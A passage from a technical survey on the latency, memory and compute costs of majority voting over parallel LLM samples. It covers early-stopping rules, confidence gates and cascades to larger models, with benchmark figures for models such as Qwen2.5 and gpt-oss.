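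When samples are generated in parallel, the vote has to wait for the longest one. Let G(ℓ) be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are no longer than ℓ tokens. The chance that N independent samples all stay within that length is G(ℓ)^N. This chance is one half when G(ℓ) = 0.5^(1/N), which is about 0.96 for N = 16. So half of all 16-sample votes have to wait for a sample longer than about 96% of single answers. In the slowest 5% of votes, the longest sample is longer than about 99.7% of single answers.

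This delay appears even with three parallel calls. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) describes a tutoring system that sends each request to three different AI agents and waits for all of them. The agents' individual median times were 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the median wait for the slowest was 4.0 seconds. On a faster service tier, the individual medians were 1.7 to 2.2 seconds and the wait was 2.4 seconds. The agents did different jobs, so these figures don't transfer directly to repeated samples of a math problem.

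Few answers are extremely long, but a group of answers is much more likely to include one than a single answer is to be one. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 extremely long answers per batch of 128 generated for training. If they occurred at that rate on every problem, a 16-sample vote would have a 30% chance of including at least one.

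A token limit caps the wait, but an ordinary vote can't count a sample that reaches the limit before giving a final answer. Wen and colleagues instead trained their model to combine several lines of reasoning, including unfinished ones. With eight lines on AIME 2024, its accuracy was 48.1% when they stopped every line as soon as the first finished, and 42.5% when they waited for all eight.

Choosing the final answer takes almost no time if the software only counts answers. A scoring model takes longer, but it can process many tokens of a finished solution each time it reads its weights, while the model that writes the solution must read its weights again for every token.

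*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to speed up beam search. A small model drafts candidate steps, and a larger model and a step scorer evaluate them. The larger model writes the steps itself until the scores are high enough to hand over to the small one. With pairs such as Qwen 1.5B and 7B, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary beam search and cut latency by up to 18%.

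Revision rounds have to run one after another because each revises the text of the one before, so their times add up. The model also has to process the earlier text again unless the software has kept its cache. In Mirzaei's experiments, three rounds of Self-Refine with the 7B model generated 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 problem, all in sequence. About five independent samples, each capped at 1,024 tokens, use the same number of tokens in total. Generating them in parallel would take at most 1,024 steps, fewer than half as many as Self-Refine took.

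Debate's waiting time falls between the two. Three copies of the model can write at the same time, but the next round can't start until the slowest copy has finished.

### A 3B vote against one 7B answer

This example uses the answer lengths from Mirzaei's experiments and assumes that one user runs Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the processor described above, with a bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second. With 8-bit weights, reading the 3.1 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-3B takes 3.1 milliseconds per token, and reading the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B takes 7.6 milliseconds.

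On MATH-500, the 3B model's answers average 550 tokens and take about 1.7 seconds each to generate. The 7B model's answers average 536 tokens and take about 4.1 seconds each. Sixteen answers from the 3B model total 8,803 tokens and take 27 seconds to generate one after another.

When samples are generated in parallel, the wait depends on the longest one. For a sample that reaches the 1,024-token limit, reading the weights takes 3.2 seconds in total. Many votes on hard problems would take that long, because at least one of the 16 samples is likely to reach the limit.

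Qwen2.5-3B's cache takes up about 37 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Even if all 16 samples ran to the limit, reading their caches would add only 0.3 seconds, for a total of 3.5 seconds. Processing the prompt would add roughly another hundredth of a second.

The vote is about as accurate as one answer from a 7B model and takes about seven times as much computation, but it finishes sooner. It saves more time in slow cases, since a 7B answer that runs to the limit takes 7.8 seconds.

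But the same machine could generate 16 samples from the 7B model in parallel. That would take at most about 8.3 seconds and score about five points higher than the 3B vote. The 3B vote mainly suits someone who can't wait that long or lacks the memory for the larger model.

### Slow processors, busy servers and long answers

The vote loses its advantage on a machine with little spare arithmetic capacity. Suppose that each second a laptop processor can read 100 billion bytes and perform 1 trillion operations. Above five samples, arithmetic then limits the speed. One 7B answer takes 41 seconds, while 16 samples from the 3B model need at least 54 seconds of arithmetic, however the software schedules them.

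A busy server has the same problem even with a fast processor, because other requests already use the spare capacity. At full use, the processor from the example needs 0.54 seconds of arithmetic for each 16-sample vote and 0.08 seconds for each 7B answer. If three problems arrive every second, the 7B model uses about a quarter of the processor's capacity, while the voting system can finish fewer than two problems per second, so its queue keeps growing.

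The table compares the cases. It leaves out prompt processing, queues and software overhead, so real times would be longer.

| Situation | One 3B answer | Sixteen 3B answers | One 7B answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, samples in turn | 1.7 s | 27 s | 4.1 s |
| One user, samples in parallel | 1.7 s | at most 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| Slower processor, samples in parallel | 17 s | at least 54 s | 41 s |
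| Busy server, processor time per problem | 0.03 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |

Long answers can also remove the advantage, because each sample has its own cache. Qwen3-8B needs 8 gigabytes for 8-bit weights and 4.5 gigabytes of cache for a 32,000-token answer. The cache averages about half its final size during generation, so with 16 samples the processor reads an average of 8 + 16 × 2.25 = 44 gigabytes for each step. At 1 terabyte per second, the vote takes about 23 minutes, compared with five and a half for a single answer.

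One equally long answer from Qwen3-32B requires an average of 32 + 4 = 36 gigabytes per step and takes about 19 minutes. The 8B vote would finish before the single 32B answer if answers were shorter than roughly 24,000 tokens, and after it if they were longer.

These examples explain why latency studies can favor parallel samples while Sadhukhan and colleagues favor larger models. Their formula assumes a busy shared service and measures its total work, whereas latency is one person's wait. Their latency measurements for different model sizes also use a batch of about 4,000 sequences. In a batch that large, one person's extra samples save nothing on weight reads and add their full share of arithmetic and cache reading.

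### From 1 to 64 parallel answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on MATH-500 in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. They mainly used s1.1-32B, a model that writes long reasoning. It generated 22.7 tokens per second when generating a single answer. They extended its reasoning to a chosen length, generated several answers in parallel and took a majority vote.

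Wang and colleagues reported that generating 16 answers instead of one raised accuracy by nearly 10 points with almost no extra latency. Generating 64 added little more accuracy and made the wait slightly longer. The sizes of the weights and caches are consistent with these small increases in latency. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the cache for 1,024 tokens takes up 0.25 gigabytes. By the end of generation, 16 answers of that length add 4 gigabytes to each memory read, and 64 answers add 16 gigabytes.

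The table gives accuracy in percent for s1.1-32B, with average latency in seconds in brackets. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Length setting, in tokens | One answer | Parallel answers | Speculative decoding | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 75.0 (96) | 79.4 (97) | 75.0 (56) | 82.3 (57) |
| 2,048 | 83.4 (158) | 86.2 (159) | 83.4 (91) | 85.9 (96) |
| 4,096 | 84.9 (281) | 88.3 (285) | 84.9 (162) | 91.7 (179) |
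| 8,192 | 85.4 (420) | 89.6 (428) | 85.4 (242) | 92.7 (283) |

Generating answers in parallel increased latency by no more than about 2%. Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 4.4 points, well below the 10-point gain, which probably applies to a favorable setting.

Generating answers in parallel can save time even when it uses many more tokens. s1.1-32B reached about 83% accuracy both by voting over parallel answers and by writing one long answer. Voting used roughly nine times as many tokens but was 1.6 times faster. Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained for long reasoning, gained little from longer answers and more from parallel ones, so voting is a natural first choice for this kind of model when one person is waiting.

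In the best-known result for a small model, s1.1-3B scored 72.4% on MATH-500 within 10 seconds. It generated 32 answers in parallel and used speculative decoding, so a vote without speculative decoding would take longer on the same machine.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity to finish a single answer sooner. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. The rules for accepting and replacing tokens preserve the main model's probabilities, so the method should not change average accuracy.

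If the main model accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model proposes γ tokens, the average number of tokens gained per check is

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

This assumes that acceptances are independent. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter draft model with QwQ-32B and found an acceptance rate of 0.781. With γ = 4, the formula gives 3.2 tokens per check. But the draft model is more than a fifth the size of QwQ-32B, so writing four guesses takes nearly as long as the check, which reduces the expected speed-up to about 1.7. The best measured speed-up was 1.64. A longer draft eventually slows the process down, because later guesses are less likely to be accepted.

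Parallel answers and draft tokens use the same arithmetic capacity. The 3B result used 32 answers and five draft tokens, so the main model could have to process 192 tokens in one pass. On a weaker processor, combining the two methods could therefore be slower than using either alone. In the table, the combination was more accurate than parallel answers alone at three of the four lengths. Speculative decoding shouldn't improve accuracy, so the gain more likely came from different numbers of answers or from chance.

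A simple program can write the draft instead of a second model. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* used one that guesses the next tokens from short repeated sequences in the text, which reduced latency on MATH-500 for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding hardware worked less well. Splitting a 14-billion-parameter model across four graphics processors made it only 1.7 times faster on average, and splitting a 1.5-billion-parameter model made it slower, probably because the processors had to wait for one another.

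### Five hours for 50 olympiad problems

In the third AI Mathematical Olympiad contest (AIMO 3), Nitarach had a five-hour limit for 50 problems and one H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. After setting aside time for software startup and delays, this left an average of 342 seconds per problem. The system ran all attempts at a problem in parallel, let them execute Python code, and chose an answer by a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. Once enough attempts agreed, it cancelled the rest.

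| Model | Attempts per problem | Average score out of 50 | Runs behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 28.3 | 3 (26, 28, 31) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 31.0 | 3 (35, 28, 30) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 26 | 1 |

One of the three runs of gpt-oss-20b with eight attempts came from another contestant's public notebook with the same settings.

Nitarach attributes the drop from 31.0 to 26 to the time limit. With 32 attempts sharing the processor, each had less time to reason, and the estimated accuracy of a single attempt fell from 0.61 to 0.52. This explanation is plausible because the extra caches and arithmetic slow down every attempt. But the evidence is weak, because the three runs with eight attempts have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so a single score of 26 could be bad luck. Single-attempt accuracy was also only 0.54 with three attempts, even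 though fewer attempts shared the processor than in the runs with eight.

The difference between the models is more convincing. With eight attempts each, gpt-oss-120b scored 8.3 points higher than the smaller model, a gap of about four standard errors based on the observed variation, but the smaller model's estimate is based on only three runs.

gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion, so the larger model needs only about 40% more arithmetic per token. Its main disadvantage is memory, because its weights take up about 75 gigabytes and leave only 5 for the caches of all eight attempts. On this machine, the larger model with fewer attempts was the better use of five hours.

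### Phones and laptops

Phones can have spare arithmetic capacity when they generate one answer at a time. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, studied the neural processing units in three OnePlus phones. These chips multiply matrices in blocks of 32 rows. When a model generates one answer, its current token fills one row and the other 31 do no useful work, so tokens from other answers generated in parallel can fill them.

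Throughput clearly rose with the number of samples on all three phones, but less than proportionally, partly because the main processor still had to calculate the scores for every token in the vocabulary. With 16 samples, this calculation took about half the total time or more. Hao and colleagues expect better results if the neural processor can take over that step.

The power measurements come from one phone, the OnePlus 12, running Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model drew more power as the number of samples grew, but the phone stayed within 5 watts. The 3-billion-parameter model drew about 4.3 watts. Eight parallel samples from the 1.5B model used less energy during generation than one answer from the 3B model. Because energy is power multiplied by time, the smaller model must have finished in less than about 86% of the larger model's time if it drew the full 5 watts.

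With eight samples, the 1.5B model was about as accurate on math problems as the 3B model with one. However, Hao and colleagues chose among the samples with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, and the average generation times and energy they compared don't include the scorer's reading of the eight solutions. They also measured some of the accuracies on server hardware instead of phones. The results are good evidence that parallel generation can be efficient on a phone, but weaker evidence that the complete method, including scoring, beats the larger model.

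Memory was less of an obstacle. With a 4,096-token context window, the 1.5B model used about 1.3 gigabytes and the 3B model about 2.4. However, the oldest of the three phones could not run models of 3 billion parameters or more because its neural processor could not address enough memory.

Ehsani and colleagues timed single answers on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, using only its main processor. They tested eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and ran each one 30 times on summarising a text in at most 100 tokens. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters had median response times acceptable for interactive use. The 8B and 9B models took well over 10 seconds, so a 550-token math solution from one of them could take about a minute.

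Larger models also used more energy per token, but OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, used about as much as models with 1 to 2 billion. The choice between two 4-bit compression formats made little difference.

The phone sat idle for 200 seconds between runs, which prevented heat from one run from affecting the next. Generating 16 answers in turn leaves no such breaks, and the processor may slow down as it warms up. Comfort also limits how hot the phone can get. *EnerInfer* (2026), a system for managing energy use on phones, takes 42°C as the highest acceptable temperature for the back of the phone. Short tests can therefore underestimate both the typical and the slowest response times in long sessions.

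*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of waiting times on a laptop. The study ran Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, each at 16 and 4 bits per parameter, on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip and 24 gigabytes of memory. Each version answered 400 math problems six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. The 9,600 answers took about 6.7 hours, an average of 2.5 seconds each.

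At that rate, five answers generated in turn would take about 13 seconds. Yang and colleagues did not measure response times or energy use, so a laptop owner can't work out from the average how long five parallel answers would take or how much battery they would use.

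## Stopping early and passing hard problems to a larger model

A fixed 16-sample vote uses 16 samples even on a problem the model always solves. A stopping rule ends sampling once the votes look settled. A cascade also sends the unsettled problems to a larger model.

### When the result can no longer change

Suppose the software is set to draw 16 samples for the bakery problem. After 11 of them, the answer 13 has eight votes, 12 has two and 12.5 has one. Even if all five remaining samples ended in 12, that answer would have only seven votes. The software can therefore stop and return 13, the same answer the full vote would give.

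If the two leading answers have v₁ and v₂ votes after n of N samples, the winner can't change once

v₁ − v₂ > N − n

This rule is completely safe but saves at most seven of 16 samples, because even a unanimous run has to reach nine votes.

Nitarach's contest system stopped as soon as four of its eight attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1. At that point, no other answer could win a plain vote, though one could still tie.

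A settled vote can still be wrong. If 12 had received the eight votes, the software would have stopped just as early and returned the wrong number of boxes. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) reports that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 mini. A stopping rule that only predicts the winner of the vote will return those wrong answers sooner.

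### Stopping on a probable winner

Larger savings require some risk of stopping on an answer that would have lost the full vote. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which estimates this risk after every sample. It looks only at the two leading answers and asks whether the leader would get more than half of their combined votes in the long run. If every long-run share was equally likely beforehand, the probability is

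P = Σ C(v₁ + v₂ + 1, j) / 2^(v₁ + v₂ + 1), summed over j from 0 to v₁

Sampling stops when P reaches 0.95. Three matching samples give a P of 0.94 and four give 0.97, so if every sample agrees, sampling stops after four. The leading answer needs six votes if a rival has one, and it needs eight if a rival has two.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which stops sampling when the most common answer's share of the votes passes a threshold. If the first two samples match, that share is already 100%, so the rule can stop far too soon. Aggarwal and colleagues found it less accurate than their own rule at the same average number of samples.

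With a limit of 40 samples, Adaptive-Consistency needed an average of 9.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, with no change in accuracy, but 26.8 for the much weaker Vicuna-13B. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested early-stopping self-consistency, which draws samples in blocks and stops when all the answers in a block agree. On MATH, with blocks of eight and a limit of 64, GPT-4 needed an average of 42.4 samples and Llama 2 7B needed 62.5.

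Llama 2's vote was right on only 7.7% of those problems, and its samples rarely agreed. All eight samples in a block agree 43% of the time if each has a 90% chance of giving the leading answer, but only 0.4% of the time if that chance is 50%. Early stopping therefore saves few samples when a weak model attempts hard problems.

Newer small models show the same pattern. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules with a fixed 16-sample vote. The table gives the percentage of computation saved. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems. The last two columns are for the paper's own rule, which also uses token probabilities.

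| Model | Adaptive-Consistency, GSM8K | Adaptive-Consistency, MATH-500 | Adaptive-Consistency, Omni-MATH | With token probabilities, GSM8K | With token probabilities, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.0 | 20.4 | 7.0 | 64.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.5 | 34.4 | 16.3 | 69.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.5 | 42.8 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 74.9 | 59.1 |

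Adaptive-Consistency stayed within 0.3 points of the full vote's accuracy in all 12 cases. The rule with token probabilities stayed within 0.8 points.

Other rules differ in what they count as agreement or in how they divide samples among problems. The method in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions written in words and solutions written as programs, and can stop when the two kinds agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, which estimates difficulty across a whole set of problems to decide how to divide samples among them. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews methods with statistical guarantees that hold no matter when sampling stops. These guarantees cover which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct.

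Checking after every sample can make the user wait longer, because the software has to draw samples one at a time, while a fixed vote can generate them all in parallel. Drawing four at a time is a reasonable compromise. Four matching answers satisfy Adaptive-Consistency's rule, so an easy problem takes one round, and a limit of 16 samples means at most four rounds.

### Using token probabilities

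Counting treats a hesitant answer and a confident one as equal votes. Kim and colleagues instead measure how concentrated the model's token probabilities were and score each answer by its least confident passages. If the first answer scores above a threshold, the software accepts it without drawing another. Otherwise, it continues with Adaptive-Consistency's rule but gives each sample a weight of

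max(1, e^(0.7z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the sample's confidence exceeds the average. A sample with z = 1 counts as about two votes, so two such samples with the same answer are enough to stop.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the confidences. If there are K possible answers and a sample has confidence C, the rule multiplies the score of that sample's answer by C and every other score by (1 − C)/(K − 1). Suppose there are three possible answers, and two samples end in 13 with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The score for 13 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other two answers each score 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The answer 13 then has 98.6% of the total score, which would pass a 95% threshold after two samples.

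With one such confidence measure, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.9 samples on MATH-500, compared with 7.4 for Adaptive-Consistency. Accuracy was 81.0%, against 81.2% for the full 16-sample vote. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output used 5.6 samples instead of 9.8 and lost no accuracy.

These savings are somewhat optimistic because Aghazadeh and colleagues needed the answer key to choose the thresholds. For each benchmark, they report the lowest threshold that came within 0.2 points of the full vote, if there was one. Li and Long measured how misleading such choices can be by picking the best of 25 voting set-ups for GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K. A nominal 95% upper limit on the chosen set-up's error rate was too low in 22.5% of repeated splits of the data. Setting the threshold on one group of problems and measuring accuracy on another would avoid this bias.

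### Voting only when the first answer looks doubtful

A gate that decides which problems to vote on could in principle beat voting on every problem, by skipping those where the vote replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In Yang and colleagues' laptop experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, a five-sample vote replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of problems and corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4 to 12.5%, depending on the model, its compression and the benchmark.

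Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, it corrected 8 of the 200 answers but made 14 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%. That drop could be due to chance (sign test, p = 0.29).

In at least 80% of the cases where voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer had no more than two of the five votes. Keeping the greedy answer unless at least three samples agree on a different one would prevent most of these errors, but it would also prevent some corrections.

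Yang and colleagues then trained gates to predict from the greedy answer and the problem text whether a vote was worthwhile. If the gate calls for a vote on a share p of problems and the greedy answer counts as one of the N votes, the average cost is

1 + (N − 1)p

answers per problem. With N = 5 and p = 0.3, that is 2.2 instead of 5. The best gates removed 36 to 79% of the computation and kept about 98% of the vote's accuracy. But the 95% intervals for that last figure reach down to between 76 and 86%, and the researchers chose each threshold on the same problems that they used to test it.

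### Voting on 198 graduate science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested whether gates could avoid harmful votes on GPQA-Diamond, a much harder benchmark with 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

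Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed the main hypotheses before testing them on 151 questions kept separate from the first 47. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on most questions, because the total gain on the others can be larger than the total loss. Suppose a model answers six questions correctly 20% of the time and four others 55% of the time, for an average of 34%. With many votes, accuracy on the first six falls to zero if a wrong answer is the most common one for each, and accuracy on the other four rises to 100%, so the average becomes 40%.

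Bahuguna's agreement gate drew eight samples and returned the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise, the gate used the 64-sample vote. It averaged 40.4 samples for Qwen and 45.6 for Llama. Its accuracy was 36.8% and 31.2%, almost the same as with 64 samples every time. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than a fixed vote. A fixed 32-sample vote, which uses fewer samples than the gate did on average, scored 36.2% and 30.3%, only 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points lower than the gate.

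The second gate used entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. If the average entropy of four samples was low, the gate accepted their leading answer. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. Bahuguna tested it on the 151 questions with available token probabilities. Stopping early reduced the number of samples needed, but accuracy again matched the full vote, at 31.8% for Qwen and about 30.5% for Llama.

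Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Bahuguna first said both gates failed because confidence didn't track correctness, but later withdrew that explanation and left the agreement gate's failure unexplained.

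The entropy gate has a clearer problem, which is that it averages over about 600 tokens, only one of which is the answer, so the average mostly reflects the wording of the solution. Measuring confidence at the answer token didn't help to choose between samples either. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its chosen option over the next by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across all questions, correct samples were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to have a large margin between these two options (82% against 76%), but Bahuguna found no such difference between samples of the same question.

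Aghazadeh and colleagues had similar trouble on GPQA-Diamond, where their confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The stopping rule that had saved many samples on MATH-500 used an average of 12.4 of the 16 samples here and scored 2.1 points below the full vote.

Bahuguna's rates come from multiple-choice science questions, so they may not carry over to math. With four options, wrong answers can't scatter as widely as on a problem with a free numerical answer, so one of them can win the vote more easily. Li and Long's result for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that voting does less harm on MATH-500. With many samples, a vote can lower accuracy only on problems where a wrong answer is the most common one, and these include problems the model never solves, where a vote can't do harm.

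### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, the small model tries every problem, and the software escalates the doubtful ones to a larger model. Let one small-model sample cost 1 and one answer from the larger model cost ρ. If the small model draws n samples per problem and the software escalates a share q of problems, the average cost is

n + qρ

The cascade is cheaper than using the larger model for everything only if n is less than (1 − q)ρ.

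If the larger model costs 10 times as much per answer as the small one, drawing four samples and escalating 40% of problems costs an average of 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 times the price of one small-model sample, compared with 10 for the larger model alone. If the larger model costs only 2.4 times as much, three samples cost more than sending every problem straight to it, even if no problems are escalated. A gate that needs only one sample could still be cheaper, since escalating 40% of problems would bring the average to 1 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.96.

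*A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) considers a case where passing a problem to the larger model costs 30 times as much as a local sample. The affordable number of local samples is then roughly 2 to 20, depending on how well their agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

The accuracy of a cascade is

(1 − q) · a_kept + q · b_escalated

where a_kept is the small model's accuracy on the problems it keeps, and b_escalated is the larger model's accuracy on the ones it receives. Suppose the small model keeps 60% of problems and gets 95% of them right, and the larger model gets 75% of the rest right. The cascade scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 87%.

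If the larger model got 97% of the kept problems right, it would score 88.2% on the full set on its own. Applying that 88.2% to the escalated problems would put the cascade at 92.3%, which is far too high because the escalated problems are harder than average. The cascade can beat the larger model only if the small model is more accurate than the larger one on the problems it keeps.

The gate therefore has to pick out the problems the small model gets wrong. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measures how well it does this with the covariance between escalation and error. This equals the share of problems that the small model gets wrong and the gate escalates, minus q (the share of all problems escalated) times the small model's error rate. Escalating at random gives a covariance of zero.

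Escalated problems also take longer, because the user waits for both models. If the small model's samples take 3 seconds in parallel and the larger model takes 10, an easy problem takes 3 seconds and an escalated one takes 13. If 40% of problems are escalated, the average is 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 seconds. A machine that can't hold both models in memory needs extra time to load the second.

### Confident mistakes and measured cascades

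A cascade can't fix a wrong answer that the gate accepts. Kim and colleagues' first step, which accepts a single confident answer, shows how often this could happen. They set each threshold using 128 separate problems with known answers, aiming for at least 90% accuracy among the accepted answers. The last column applies the cost formula, assuming that every problem without an accepted answer goes to a model 10 times as expensive.

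| Model | Accepted on GSM8K | Wrong among accepted, GSM8K | Accepted on MATH-500 | Wrong among accepted, MATH-500 | Cascade cost on MATH-500 (larger model = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.0% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 2.2% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 2.4% | 38.4% | 8.3% | 7.2 |

Llama would keep so few MATH-500 problems that the cascade would cost more than the larger model alone. Qwen would keep 192 of the 500 problems and get 16 of them wrong, so the cascade's accuracy could not exceed 96.8%, even if the larger model solved every problem passed to it.

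Kim and colleagues did not run a cascade, but their tests of Gemma 3 27B allow a realistic estimate of how much computation one would save. Judging by the computation for their 16-sample votes, one MATH-500 answer takes about 3.1 trillion operations with the 4B model and 18.2 trillion with the 27B model. Passing 66% of the problems to the 27B model would bring the average to about 15.1 trillion, 17% less than using the 27B model for everything. The saving would probably be smaller, because harder problems tend to need longer answers. The 4B model's six confident mistakes could lower accuracy by at most 1.2 points from the 27B model's 77.6%.

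Stopping early with the 4B model alone is a worse choice if the 27B model is available. Even with token probabilities, the 4B model's vote took 25.6 trillion operations and scored 71.4%, while one answer from the 27B model took fewer operations and was more accurate.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a cascade based on agreement between different models. Two models answer first, and the software accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, it calls the other two models in the panel and uses all four answers. On MATH-500, the first two models disagreed on 11% of problems, so the average was 2 + 0.11 × 2 = 2.22 calls per problem. Accuracy was 95.6%, the same as when all four models answered every problem, while repeated samples from one model scored 91.8% at the same average number of calls.

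Agreement between two different models is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two samples from one model, because different models are less likely to share a mistake. The cascade still accepts any mistake they share. The escalation rate was only 3% on GSM8K but 60 to 70% on the AIME and GPQA, so on those harder benchmarks the cascade made 3.2 to 3.4 calls per problem and saved at most a fifth of the full panel's calls. Counting calls treats all four models as equally expensive.
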